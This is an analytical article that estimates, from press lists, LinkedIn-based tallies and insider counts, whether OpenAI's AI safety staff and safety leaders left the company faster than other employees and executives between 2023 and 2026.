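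Reporters look much harder for safety staff who leave OpenAI than for payroll staff who leave, and this alone can create an apparent difference in attrition. If 20 of 200 safety staff and 200 of 2,000 other staff left a hypothetical company in a year, both groups would lose 10%. But if the press named ten of the safety leavers and 20 of the others, a count of news stories would give rates of 5% and 1%, making safety staff appear five times as likely to leave.

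Among safety staff, critics are the easiest to find. Transformer counted people "known for their concerns about AI safety", so it could miss departures by people who did the same work but didn't talk about it in public. Wang said in 2026 that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading AI companies. If she was roughly right, many people with similar views still work at these companies, and any estimate of the share of critics who have left should include them in the total.

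OpenAI's exit agreements probably made some departing employees say less. Vox reported in May 2024, in a passage that Mowshowitz quoted, that departing employees would lose their equity, which could be worth millions of dollars, unless they promised not to criticize the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. Saunders said "no comment" when asked why he had quit. Even with such agreements, departures are much easier to discover than the reasons for them. Transformer found O'Keefe's exit on his LinkedIn profile, and a patient researcher could find the exits of less famous people the same way.

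Kokotajlo's estimate is more useful than a list of headlines mainly because an insider can count colleagues who leave without a public statement. By August 2024, he and Goldman had a broader picture than Transformer had in May. Some of the difference came from later exits, but an insider also knows who stayed, and press lists rarely include those people.

In his May 2024 post, Mowshowitz asked three AI chatbots to name the ten people, past or present, who had mattered most to AGI safety at OpenAI. More than 70% of the people they named had left, which he treated as a sign that something was badly wrong. But the answers included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had left in 2021. A list with no start date can include more people who have left as time passes, especially when some of them become well known for their later work. Mowshowitz also corrected the post because he had at first counted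 Miles Brundage, who was still at OpenAI, as having left.

The same post has a better example of the problem. Mowshowitz noticed that Schulman, Jeffrey Wu and Brundage had all stayed, and suggested this fitted the pattern because none had obvious "safety branding" and their main work seemed to be on other things. By the end of August, Schulman and Wu were on Goldman's list of departed AGI safety researchers. Brundage resigned in October, and the press reported that OpenAI had lost another AI safety expert.

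## What happened to the staff of November 2023

Kokotajlo's estimate covers about 30 people, and about 740 others worked at OpenAI when the board removed Altman. To tell whether safety staff left faster, one must also know how many of those others left. In autumn 2024, two projects used the November 2023 letter to find out, one by a financial news site and the other by orthonormal, a user of the forum LessWrong.

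### Two follow-ups of the same people

For *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024), Sherwood News gave the latest published copy of the letter it could find, which had 702 names, to Live Data Technologies, a company that specializes in detecting job changes. The company checked the names against LinkedIn and other public employment data and found that 41 of the 702 had left OpenAI by September 2024. That is an attrition rate of 5.8% over about ten months, or roughly 7% a year.

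Orthonormal started from the same 702 names but also tried to cover the people who weren't on the list. The letter leaked three times, with 505, 667 and then 702 signatures, so the copies show roughly when each person signed. Orthonormal compared the copies with a public spreadsheet of departures and the reported headcount of 770, and by late September 2024 had verified 56 departures of full-time employees. The counts also appear on the page of orthonormal's play-money prediction market, *How many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505*, on how many of the slower signers would still be at OpenAI a year later.

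| Position on the letter | Employees | Known to have left | Attrition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the first 505 names | 505 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Added between the first and last leaks | 197 | 13 | 6.6% |
| Not on the last leaked copy | 68 | 19 | 27.9% |
| Everyone | 770 | 56 | 7.3% |

Orthonormal described these rates as lower bounds, because some departures were probably still missing.

The two projects agree closely where they overlap. Orthonormal, one person working with a spreadsheet, found 37 leavers among the 702 people on the letter, and Live Data, a company that tracks job changes, found 41. They may not have found exactly the same people, and both relied heavily on public information, so they could have missed some of the same leavers.

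The third row is less certain than the others because its 68 people are a remainder (770 minus 702) and not a list of names. They weren't all opponents of Altman either, since people kept signing the letter after the last leaked copy. Gizmodo (2024) reported 738 final signatures and Reason reported 749. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Greg Brockman later put the figure at about 95% of employees, which would be about 730. So around half of the 68, and perhaps more, signed after the last leak.

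### Safety staff were often missing from the letter

Orthonormal also listed the leavers who had worked on Superalignment or closely with it, including some policy and governance researchers. There were 19 of them, which leaves 37 leavers from the rest of the company. (The number of leavers who were missing from the last leaked copy is also 19, but this is a coincidence.)

| Position on the letter | Leavers from Superalignment and close collaborators | Other leavers |
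|---|---|---|
| Among the first 505 names | 4 | 20 |
| Added between the first and last leaks | 4 | 9 |
| Not on the last leaked copy | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 19 | 37 |

Eleven of the 19 safety leavers (58%) are not among the 702 names, compared with 8 of the 37 other leavers (22%). Live Data could therefore have found at most eight of the 19 safety leavers. Sherwood News noted that many of the researchers and executives on its list of notable exits had not signed. The 5.8% figure is a reasonable estimate for the people who signed, but it is poor evidence of whether safety staff stayed.

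Safety researchers were underrepresented among the letter's signers before most of them left. In November 2023, a LessWrong commenter looked up who wrote an OpenAI paper on interpreting language models automatically. Nine of the ten researchers still worked at OpenAI, and five of those nine had signed, compared with about 90% of the company. Nine people is a tiny sample, but the commenter chose the paper before anyone knew which of the researchers would leave.

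The missing names affect the departure rate much less for the company as a whole. Live Data's 41 leavers plus the 19 who weren't on the letter make 60 out of 770, or 7.8%, compared with 7.3% in orthonormal's tally. By either count, more than 90% of the November 2023 staff were apparently still at OpenAI ten months later.

### A first estimate of the rate ratio

Neither project published how many safety staff stayed, so calculating a rate ratio requires another source. The simplest is Kokotajlo, whose figures imply that 14 of about 30 AGI safety staff had left.

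If his 14 leavers are among orthonormal's 56, the other 42 came from the remaining 740 employees. The attrition rates are then:

- AGI safety staff: 14 ÷ 30 = 47%
- everyone else: 42 ÷ 740 = 5.7%

The group's departure rate was 8.2 times everyone else's, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 13. At everyone else's rate, the group of 30 would have lost one or two people instead of 14. Using Live Data's 5.8% as the rate for everyone else gives a ratio of 8.0, so the choice between the two projects' figures barely changes the result.

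However, this calculation combines two sources that cover different periods and use different definitions. Orthonormal's tally follows a cohort from November 20, 2023 to late September 2024. Kokotajlo's count ends a month earlier and has no exact starting date. Orthonormal's safety list has 19 names, while Kokotajlo's figures imply 14 leavers, so the calculation puts at least five people whom orthonormal linked to Superalignment under "everyone else".

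The interval from 5 to 13 accounts only for chance, not for these mismatches or Kokotajlo's rounding. The ratio would be 5.8 if 10 of 28 people had left and 10.9 if 18 of 32 had.

### How the size of the safety group changes the answer

Another approach is to keep orthonormal's split of 19 safety leavers and 37 others, and vary the assumed size of the group that the 19 came from. This avoids mixing two counts of leavers and shows how much the result depends on the group's size, which is the number outsiders know least about.

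| Safety staff in November 2023 | Their attrition rate | Everyone else's | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Unnoticed other leavers needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 54% | 5.0% | 10.8 (7.0 to 16.7) | 362 |
| 50 | 38% | 5.1% | 7.4 (4.6 to 11.9) | 237 |
| 80 | 24% | 5.4% | 4.4 (2.7 to 7.3) | 127 |
| 110 | 17% | 5.6% | 3.1 (1.8 to 5.2) | 77 |
| 200 | 9.5% | 6.5% | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.5) | 17 |
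| 261 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.7) | 0 |

A group of 35 consists of Kokotajlo's 30 plus a few of the policy researchers and collaborators orthonormal included. A group of 110 consists of Kokotajlo's 30 plus the 80 people Weng counted in Safety Systems. The larger figure is probably too high for November 2023, because Weng gave her count a year later, after OpenAI had roughly doubled in size.

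The ratio of 3.1 for a group of 110 is also probably too low. Orthonormal's 19 names come from Superalignment and the people around it, so anyone else who left Safety Systems is either among the 37 other leavers or missing from the tally. The calculation adds 80 people to the safety group but counts none of them as leavers. If five of the 37 had worked in Safety Systems, the ratio would be 4.5.

The two rates would be equal only if about 261 of the 770 employees, a third of the company, had been safety staff. Later figures make that share look very unlikely. Kolter's total of about 200 people working on safety at OpenAI is from May 2026, and The Information put the whole company at roughly 4,500 employees that July, so safety staff made up about 4.4% of it. At that share, about 34 of the 770 would have been safety staff. The share may well have been higher in 2023, but it would have needed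 to be almost eight times as high for the rates to be equal.

The row for 200 is included because someone might apply Kolter's figure to the 2023 staff. That would assume that OpenAI's safety staff did not grow at all while the company became almost six times larger. Under that assumption, the ratio is 1.5 with an interval that includes 1, which would suggest hardly any gap.

### How many departures could the tally have missed?

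Orthonormal certainly missed some people, so the last column of the table shows how many more departures from the rest of the company would make its attrition rate equal to the safety group's. For a safety group of 50, the attrition rate is 38%, and 38% of the other 720 employees is about 274. The tally has 37, so Orthonormal would have to have missed 237.

Missed departures do not affect the ratio if orthonormal missed the same share in both groups. If orthonormal found half of the leavers in each group, for example, both true rates would be twice as high. The true gap is smaller only if orthonormal found a larger share of the safety leavers than of the others. For missed departures to explain the whole gap, orthonormal would have to have found every safety leaver but only about one in seven of the others if the safety group had 50 people, or one in eleven if it had 35.

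It would be about one in three for a group of 110, which is easier to believe because most other departures get little attention. So the tally is strong evidence that people who worked on long-term risk left faster than everyone else, but weaker evidence that safety staff as a whole did.

### Problems with profiles and staff lists

Some of the possible errors in these records would matter a great deal, while others would barely change the result.

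Outdated profiles could make Live Data's figure too low. Revelio Labs, another workforce data company, says people can be slow to update their profiles after changing jobs, especially if they were laid off, and it uses a statistical model to correct its own figures for recent months. Sherwood News also warned that some profiles might be out of date and that some employees might have no public data. Live Data's analysis ended only weeks before publication, so it had little time to pick up people who left in late summer. If it missed as many departures as it found, the attrition rate among signatories would be 11.7% instead of 5.8%, and Kokotajlo's 47% would still be four times as high.

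People also edit their profiles in ways that can affect who counts as safety staff. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, a study of monthly records from 2020 to 2026, found that 19.7% of established LinkedIn users in the United States had edited the title or description of a job after leaving it. People were much more likely to change employers around the time of such an edit. A former OpenAI engineer applying to a safety nonprofit might emphasize safety work that took up a small part of the old job, while one applying to a startup might leave it out. Orthonormal's safety list is short and most of the people on it were well known, so edited profiles probably had little effect on it. They would be a bigger problem for anyone sorting all 770 employees into safety staff and others.

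Another LessWrong user questioned whether two people in the tally had been full-time employees. Orthonormal replied that one described himself as a technical program manager from September 2023 and the other as a research engineer from April 2023 to March 2024. Only one of them is on the safety list, so removing both leaves the ratio for a group of 35 at about 11.

O'Keefe and Lachman may not belong in the safety group, given the jobs they held, and moving both out would lower the ratio from 10.8 to 9.7. Orthonormal listed two policy researchers, Girish Sastry and Gretchen Krueger, separately from the Superalignment group, and moving them into the safety group would raise the ratio. Leaving out Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, who were reportedly dismissed, would still give a ratio of 9.6.

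The staff list is imperfect. An Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) gave the headcount as 770 but said AP could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Orthonormal asked other forum users for better evidence of the 770 figure or, ideally, a full staff list, after several failed attempts to find either. An error in the headcount could change the attrition rate of the 68 people missing from the letter a lot. If the true headcount was 790, there were 88 of them, and their rate falls from 28% to 22%. The comparison between safety staff and everyone else would change little, because with 35 safety staff, any headcount from 700 to 850 gives a ratio between about 10 and 12.

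The order of the signatures is poor evidence of anything. According to Briefly, Brockman recalled that so many people signed at once that Google Docs temporarily crashed, and a LessWrong user had heard that adding names was slow for this reason. Some people therefore appear lower on the list than they otherwise would, and others were asleep or away that weekend. The attrition rates of 4.8% and 6.6% are too close to support Orthonormal's initial suspicion that OpenAI would treat quick signing as a test of loyalty and that slow signers would leave more often. The ratio of the two rates is 1.4, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.7. Orthonormal later dropped the idea, after finding that about 90% of the slower signers on other teams had stayed. The ratios for safety staff don't depend on the order of signing.

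### Were safety leavers easier to find?

The most serious objection is that orthonormal may have known more about safety staff than about other staff. Many LessWrong users care about AI risk and are more likely to hear about an alignment researcher's exit than a recruiter's.

The tally's history shows that this happened. An early count on the page for *How many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505*, made before Schulman left in August 2024, had 30 departures. Orthonormal later added seven safety researchers whose exits had gone unnoticed (Kirchner, Burns, Wu, Uesato, Bills, Burda and Markov) and credited Kokotajlo with the names. Goldman listed the same seven, plus Schulman, as having left after Sutskever and Leike. No former employee supplied the names of people whose exits from finance or marketing had gone unnoticed.

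The tally and Kokotajlo's estimate are not fully independent, because he supplied more than a third of the names on orthonormal's safety list.

If those seven people are counted as still employed, as if Kokotajlo had never helped, the safety group has 12 leavers instead of 19. With 35 safety staff, the ratio falls from 10.8 to 6.8, with an interval of 3.9 to 11.9. With 110, it falls from 3.1 to 1.9. This undercounts safety departures, because the seven really had left, but the gap for the narrow group remains even without Kokotajlo's help.

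The spreadsheet of departures also included people who had never worked at OpenAI but listed it as an employer because they had made a custom version of ChatGPT. Early on, orthonormal did not check further when a name on the spreadsheet matched a name on the letter, so a few of those departures may have been false. Most people on the letter did not work on safety, so such mistakes would mainly have raised the attrition rate of non-safety staff and made the gap between them and safety staff look smaller than it was.

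A better method is to start from the staff list and look up everyone, including the people nobody has heard about. Orthonormal began doing this after closing the prediction market in December 2024, using November 22, 2024 as the end date. In the provisional results, only half of the people on Superalignment and Policy Research, the two teams most concerned with the long-term risks of AGI, were still at OpenAI, compared with about 90% of everyone else.

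That gives attrition rates of about 50% and 10%, a ratio of about 5. This ratio is probably the best single estimate for this cohort, because one person applied the same method to both groups over the same year. It is lower than the ratio of 8 mainly because everyone else's attrition rate is higher. Ten percent of the roughly 720 other employees is about 72 people, nearly twice the 37 other leavers in the September tally. Some of the additional people must have left in October and November, but the fuller check probably also included earlier leavers who were missing from the September tally.

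The result was still rough because both percentages are rounded, orthonormal did not give the size of the two teams, and information was missing or incomplete for 73 of the 770 employees. If all 73 had worked outside the two teams and had left, everyone else's attrition rate would have been about 20%, and people on Superalignment and Policy Research would still have left at about two and a half times that rate.

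"Everyone else" also includes accountants, recruiters and marketing staff, whose job prospects differ from those of an AI researcher with offers from several rival labs. If researchers in general left OpenAI more often than office staff, part of the gap would exist because safety staff are researchers, not because they work on safety. Orthonormal didn't publish separate rates for researchers outside the safety teams, so this cohort can only be used to compare safety staff with all other staff.

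## Safety leaders compared with founders and executives

OpenAI's safety leaders had more in common with its founders and executives than with its recruiters and accountants. The founders and executives held similar rank, many had been at the company just as long, and they too could start a company or join a rival. If they left about as often as the safety leaders did, rank alone could explain the safety leaders' exits.

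### The founders

The founders are the easiest group to define, because OpenAI named 11 people when it launched in 2015. Siegler, a technology writer, lists the names from the launch post: Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Brockman, Sutskever, and seven "founding members" (Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba).

According to Business Insider, Schulman was the eighth founder to leave, and only Altman, Brockman and Zaremba remained. Maginative (2024) dates the last three exits to February (Karpathy), May (Sutskever) and August 2024 (Schulman). Five founders must therefore have left before 2024, and six were still there in early November 2023. The count has to start before the board removed Altman, because Brockman resigned in response and neither man was formally at the company for the next few days.

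Three of those six founders left within about nine months, an attrition rate of 50%. That is close to the 47% for AGI safety staff and far above the roughly 10% that orthonormal found for everyone else after a year. But with only six people, one more or one fewer exit would have changed the rate by 17 percentage points, and its 95% interval is 12% to 88%.

Some published counts of the remaining founders are lower than three. The South China Morning Post counted two in August 2024 because Brockman had just gone on leave, but he came back, so he counts as retained. In April 2026 The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* also counted two, Altman and Brockman. It did not name Zaremba among the departed leaders, so it may have omitted him by mistake. If Zaremba had left by then, four of the six founders would have left in 29 months.

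### Two founders who also worked on safety

Sutskever and Schulman belong to both groups. Sutskever co-led Superalignment. Schulman, who helped launch ChatGPT, said he was moving to Anthropic "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). Goldman named both men among the departed AGI safety staff, so the table is based on the assumption that Kokotajlo's figures of 14 leavers and 30 staff include them.

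| Where the two men count | AGI safety staff who left | Founders who left | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both men in both groups | 14 of 30 (47%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0.9 (0.4 to 2.3) |
| Both men in safety only | 14 of 30 (47%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1.9 (0.3 to 11) |
| Both men in founders only | 12 of 28 (43%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) |
| Sutskever in safety, Schulman in founders | 13 of 29 (45%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.5) |

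The last row probably best fits the jobs Sutskever and Schulman held in November 2023, since Sutskever was already running a safety team and Schulman's work was broader. The choice of row makes little difference, though, because every interval includes 1. In the second row, the founders' rate depends entirely on Karpathy, a research scientist who was the only founder without a safety role to leave that year.

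The founders are also a poor comparison for most of the 30 AGI safety staff, who were researchers without a leadership post. Of the 14 who left, only Sutskever, Leike and Schulman were senior leaders. Of the other 27 staff, 11 left, or 41%, still about four times the rate for the rest of the company. So high turnover among senior leaders can't explain why lower-ranking AGI safety researchers left so often. It may explain why the safety leaders left, but they are better compared with other executives than with founders.

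### The executives who left in 2024

None of the three executives who announced their exits on September 25, 2024 (Murati, McGrew and Zoph) held a safety post. Murati, who had been at OpenAI for six and a half years, said she wanted "to create the time and space to do my own exploration" (O'Brien, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, 2024). Hours later McGrew wrote that it was "time for me to take a break", and Zoph described "a natural point for me to explore new opportunities" (The Hill). Altman announced several new appointments the same day (Axios, *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart*, 2024).

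*Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) cites press reports that Murati had sent Altman a private memo questioning his management and had taken her concerns to the board, which relied on them in part when it removed him. Sutskever had voted for the removal. The boardroom conflict may therefore have contributed to both departures. Of the two, only Sutskever worked on safety, and his safety role may not fully explain why he left.

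At least one of the three exits was temporary. Zoph left for Thinking Machines, the startup Murati founded, and returned to OpenAI with others from there in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. He still counts in the 2024 attrition rate, but OpenAI regained some of the lost expertise.

At least seven leaders without a safety post left OpenAI between November 2023 and November 2024: Murati, McGrew, Zoph, Karpathy, Peter Deng, Chris Clark and Sherry Lachman. (Clark and Lachman were two of the doubtful names on the grants announcement.) Five safety leaders left in the same period: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Brundage and Weng. Safety leaders were five of the 12 named leavers, or 42%. Counting Sutskever and Schulman as founders instead would cut this to three of 12, or 25%.

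Both percentages leave out the leaders who stayed, so neither is an attrition rate. Computing a rate for all of OpenAI's senior leaders would require a complete, dated list of them, which nobody appears to have published.

The closest thing to such a list is a photograph The New York Times took in March 2023 of Altman, Brockman, Murati and Sutskever as the company's senior executives. Eighteen months later, Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out in Fortune that Murati and Sutskever had left and Brockman was on leave. If Brockman's leave is not counted as an exit, two of the four had left, Sutskever from safety and Murati from outside it. This may overstate turnover among senior leaders, because Fortune ran the picture to show how many had gone, and a photograph of four people who had all stayed would not have made the news.

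The safety leaders who left had been at OpenAI about as long as the other leaders who left. Sutskever had been there for about eight and a half years, Schulman for almost nine and Brundage for more than six, compared with nearly eight for McGrew and six and a half for Murati. A difference in tenure is therefore unlikely to distort a comparison between these five people, but it could still distort one between all safety leaders and all other leaders.

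### Turnover by post

Choosing posts first and then looking up who held them avoids some of the bias in a list of people who left. The safety posts below are the heads of the four safety teams that had a head by the start of 2024. The other posts are the heads of research, technology, consumer product and operations.

| Post | Holder around the end of 2023 | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever | Had left |
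| Superalignment | Jan Leike | Had left |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Had moved to another job at OpenAI |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Had left |
| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | Had left |
| Research | Bob McGrew | Had left |
| Technology | Mira Murati | Had left |
| Consumer product | Peter Deng | Had left |
| Operations | Brad Lightcap | Still in post |

Four of the five safety leaders left OpenAI (80%), as did three of the four other leaders (75%). The rate ratio is 1.1, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.2. Both groups left at far higher rates than ordinary staff.

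Reclassifying one person changes which group left at the higher rate. If Sutskever counts as chief scientist and not as a safety leader, three of four safety leaders left (75%) and four of five other leaders did (80%). If he remains a safety leader and Altman and Brockman join the other leaders, that group's rate falls to three of six, and the ratio of the safety leaders' rate to theirs rises to 1.6, with an interval from 0.6 to 4.0. The table also omits the heads of finance, law and communications, whose departure rate could raise or lower the ratio. It lists Brundage, McGrew and Deng under the titles they had when they left, which may have been new.

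The safety side did worse on a stricter measure, whether leaders still held their posts. All five safety leaders had lost or given up theirs within the year. Madry stayed at OpenAI to work on AI reasoning, but he no longer led the Preparedness team.

The pattern continued after 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had succeeded Madry as head of Preparedness, left that role in early 2025 to do hands-on healthcare work, calling himself an intern. OpenAI then spread the team's work over several groups. In early 2026 it hired a new head of Preparedness, who was still at the company that July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems and held the post for about 20 months. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*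 (2026) reported that Jain, his interim successor, had already led safety teams at the company.

The five safety teams (including Mission Alignment) had lost eight heads by August 2026. Five of the heads gave up the post by leaving OpenAI: Sutskever, Leike, Brundage, Weng and Heidecke. Madry, Candela and Achiam moved to other work there, though Achiam later left. Counting all eight as departures at the time they gave up their posts would overstate the attrition rate.

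Other posts had a similar mix of exits and moves. Kevin Weil moved from chief product officer to OpenAI's science research group, then left in April 2026. Lightcap, chief operating officer for four years, moved to "special projects" that month and left in August, according to Entrepreneur's *A Top OpenAI Exec Just Jumped Ship to ‘Start Something New.’* Mark Chen was still chief research officer in July 2026.

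Achiam, Weil and Lightcap each moved to a new job at OpenAI and then left. Any count with a fixed end date can miss such departures. One that ended in June 2026 would have counted Achiam and Lightcap, a safety leader and an executive, as having stayed.

OpenAI closed three safety teams, which also makes it harder to compare how often posts changed hands. A company always needs someone to run research or operations, but a safety post that ended after ten months can't pass to a successor.

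### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, just after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on important safety decisions. Its first members were Altman, some of the other directors and five employees: Madry, Weng, Schulman, Matt Knight (head of security) and Jakub Pachocki (the new chief scientist).

OpenAI named these five people before anyone knew who would leave, so they form a small but genuine cohort. By April 2025, 11 months later, Weng and Schulman had left the company, an attrition rate of two in five (40%). Madry had changed roles within the company, and only Knight and Pachocki were in the same or similar roles.

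All three people who left or changed jobs worked mainly on safety, and the two who stayed in their jobs ran security and research. If any three of the five had been equally likely to leave or change jobs, the probability of this split would have been one in ten. Exits alone are weaker evidence, because the probability that both people who left would be safety people by chance was three in ten.

The committee comparison therefore suggests higher turnover among safety leaders, unlike the comparison of posts. But the two comparisons overlap, since Weng and Madry appear in both. A safety committee was also likely to include the executives most involved in disputes about safety, and this one left out Murati and McGrew, who were about to leave. If they were counted alongside Knight and Pachocki, two of the four other leaders would have left, compared with two of the three safety leaders.

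### Executive departures in 2025

Few safety leaders seem to have left OpenAI in 2025. Gizmodo's timeline lists only one, Vallone, although its writer said he might have missed some. The Next Web counted at least 12 senior executives who left that year.

If Vallone was one of those 12, safety leaders made up 8% of the senior leavers, compared with 25% to 42% in the year after the letter. The two tallies come from different writers who defined "senior" differently, so the size of the drop is unreliable. But almost all the known senior leavers in the later year worked outside safety, which counts against the claim that safety leaders always leave faster than other leaders.

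### The executives who left in 2026

Departures picked up again in 2026. A list that Expansión (2026), a Mexican business magazine, compiled in August has ten names. Three worked on safety or ethics: Achiam, Heidecke and Bakalar. The other seven were:

- Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science
- Bill Peebles, who led the team behind Sora
- Srinivas Narayanan, chief technology officer for enterprise applications
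- Kate Rouch, chief marketing officer
- Fidji Simo, who ran applications and later most of the business
- Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer
- Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer

Three of ten is 30%, so it is disproportionate only if safety leaders held less than 30% of the senior posts. Suppose *s* is the share of senior posts that safety leaders held. The rate ratio is then:

rate ratio = (safety leavers ÷ other leavers) × ((1 − *s*) ÷ *s*)

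| Safety leaders' share of senior posts | Rate ratio for Expansión's list | Chance of three or more safety names in ten if both groups left at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 | 7% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 32% |
| 30% | 1.0 | 62% |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of its senior leaders worked on safety. It was probably below 30%, since safety staff were only about 4% of all employees by then. But safety may have had a larger share of leaders than of staff, because OpenAI had heads of safety systems, alignment, preparedness, mission alignment and ethics, often for teams much smaller than those in sales or engineering. Three safety leaders among ten departures would be fairly surprising if the share was 10%, but unremarkable if it was 20%.

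### How the choice of list changes the share

The share also depends on whose list is used. Entrepreneur counted Lightcap as the fifth senior executive to leave since April, after Simo and three people who left in April. That count omits Heidecke and Achiam, who had both left in July. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese tally from mid-July, counted at least 11. It added Joanne Jang, the head of OpenAI Labs, and three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's computing project, who had moved to Meta.

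| List | Leavers from safety or ethics | All leavers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur, August | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| 智东西, July | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Expansión, August | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Mint, autumn | 4 | 11 | 36% |

Other outlets published only totals. Business Insider counted 13 senior exits in 2026 by August 21. TechRadar counted the data center chief, Chris Malone, as the fourteenth, and noted that he reported to a vice president and was one of the least senior people on these lists. Including people of his rank adds more infrastructure and product managers, and would presumably add more safety managers too.

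None of the four lists is complete. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, left in July. Adding her to Expansión's list would make four of the 11 people on it safety leaders.

Bakalar, by contrast, may not count as a senior leader if the term requires being an executive or running a team. The press called her head of ethics, but the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* quotes an anonymous source who said she was the company's only dedicated ethicist. Excluding both her and Agarwal makes the share two of nine, or 22%.

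Combining the lists with later reports gives a broader total of 18 departures for 2026. Five of them, or 28%, were from safety and ethics (Achiam, Heidecke, Bakalar, Agarwal and Robinson). The others are Expansión's seven, Jang, the three from Stargate, Malone and Katti, who announced his exit in October. Leaving out Bakalar and Robinson, who had senior jobs but apparently no team of the required kind, gives three of 16, or 19%.

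### Counting the leaders who stayed

One can also estimate the missing denominator, the number of safety leaders, by listing them by name. At least six people seem to have led safety, alignment or ethics work around the start of 2026: Achiam, Heidecke, Bakalar, Agarwal, Glaese and Jain. Four of the six (67%) had left by mid-August.

Of the 17 named founders and executives, 11 had left by the same date (Expansión's seven, Jang and the three from Stargate). Altman, Brockman, Chen, Malone, Katti and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, were still there. That is a departure rate of 65%, almost exactly the same as for the safety leaders.

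Both rates are far too high, because leaders who stay seldom make the news. OpenAI had thousands of employees by 2026 and must have had many more than 17 team heads and executives outside safety. If there were 40, and ten safety leaders instead of six, and nobody else left, the rates would be 40% for safety leaders and 28% for the others, a ratio of 1.5. If there were 40 other leaders but only six safety leaders, the ratio would be 2.4. The ratio would fall below 1 only if the press had overlooked a larger share of the safety leaders who stayed than of the other leaders who stayed.

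I would expect the opposite?

### Health, closures and dismissals in disguise

Some of the 2026 exits had personal causes.

Simo stepped down because of a chronic illness and became a part-time adviser, and Rouch left to focus on recovering from cancer. Narayanan reportedly wanted more time with his family, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026).

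Taking Simo and Rouch off Expansión's list would raise the safety share from three of ten to three of eight, or 38%. But a fair comparison would also have to remove any safety staff who left for health or family reasons, and their reasons are less clear. Bakalar, for example, declined to comment. An attrition rate avoids this problem because it counts departures regardless of the reason. Only Simo's departure is debatable, since she still advises the company, and counting her as retained gives three of nine.

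Two other leaders, both outside safety, left after OpenAI shut down or began breaking up their teams. OpenAI shut down Sora in March 2026, and Peebles left in April. Weil left on the same day as Peebles, while OpenAI was absorbing his science group into other research teams. OpenAI had done much the same with Superalignment, a safety team, in 2024.

Some executives may also have left under pressure. A source told Axios that people viewed the August departures as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". If so, the company wanted some of the leaders outside safety to go, and safety leaders could have resigned by choice more often than their peers even if both groups left at the same overall rate.

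This description comes from one anonymous source, and it is unclear whether it was meant to cover the safety leaders who left that summer. The public record only partly matches it. OpenAI gave Dresser most of Lightcap's responsibilities in April, which would be odd if it thought she was failing, but it replaced her four months later. Lightcap said he was leaving to "start something new" (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). Brockman publicly credited Dresser with leading the revenue organization through a formative period, but companies usually praise departing executives, so his remark is weak evidence of why she left.

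Short tenures were common among both safety leaders and executives in 2026. Dresser had been chief revenue officer for eight months, and Malone had run data centers for 17. On the safety side, Bakalar stayed less than a year, Achiam led Mission Alignment for 16 months, and Heidecke ran Safety Systems for about 20. Fortune (2026) looked at four women OpenAI had hired or promoted into top business jobs over about two years (Simo, Friar, Rouch and Dresser) and found that only Friar was still in her original role. Fortune chose the four after most of them had gone, so the 75% departure rate is not representative of executives, but it does show that some top business jobs also had short tenures.

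OpenAI filled some of these jobs faster than others. It named Dali Rajic, from the cybersecurity company Wiz, as Dresser's successor when it announced her exit, and divided Malone's work among at least three people. In November 2026 it hired Cat Wu from Anthropic to lead product management for its core products, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026). An interim head from inside the company took over Heidecke's post. Nobody replaced Bakalar, and OpenAI told the Financial Times that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team".

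## How rapid hiring changes the comparison

OpenAI has hired far more people since November 2023 than it has lost. Hiring changes the headcounts used to calculate departure rates, and new staff may take over some of the leavers' work.

### Headcount from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its headcount for any of these dates, so the figures come from the press and a former employee. Sherwood News gave roughly 770 employees for November 2023 and 1,700 for September 2024, and Obsolete used the same numbers. For 2025, a former engineer's blog post, summarized in Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny*, described growth from about 1,000 people to 3,000 in a year.

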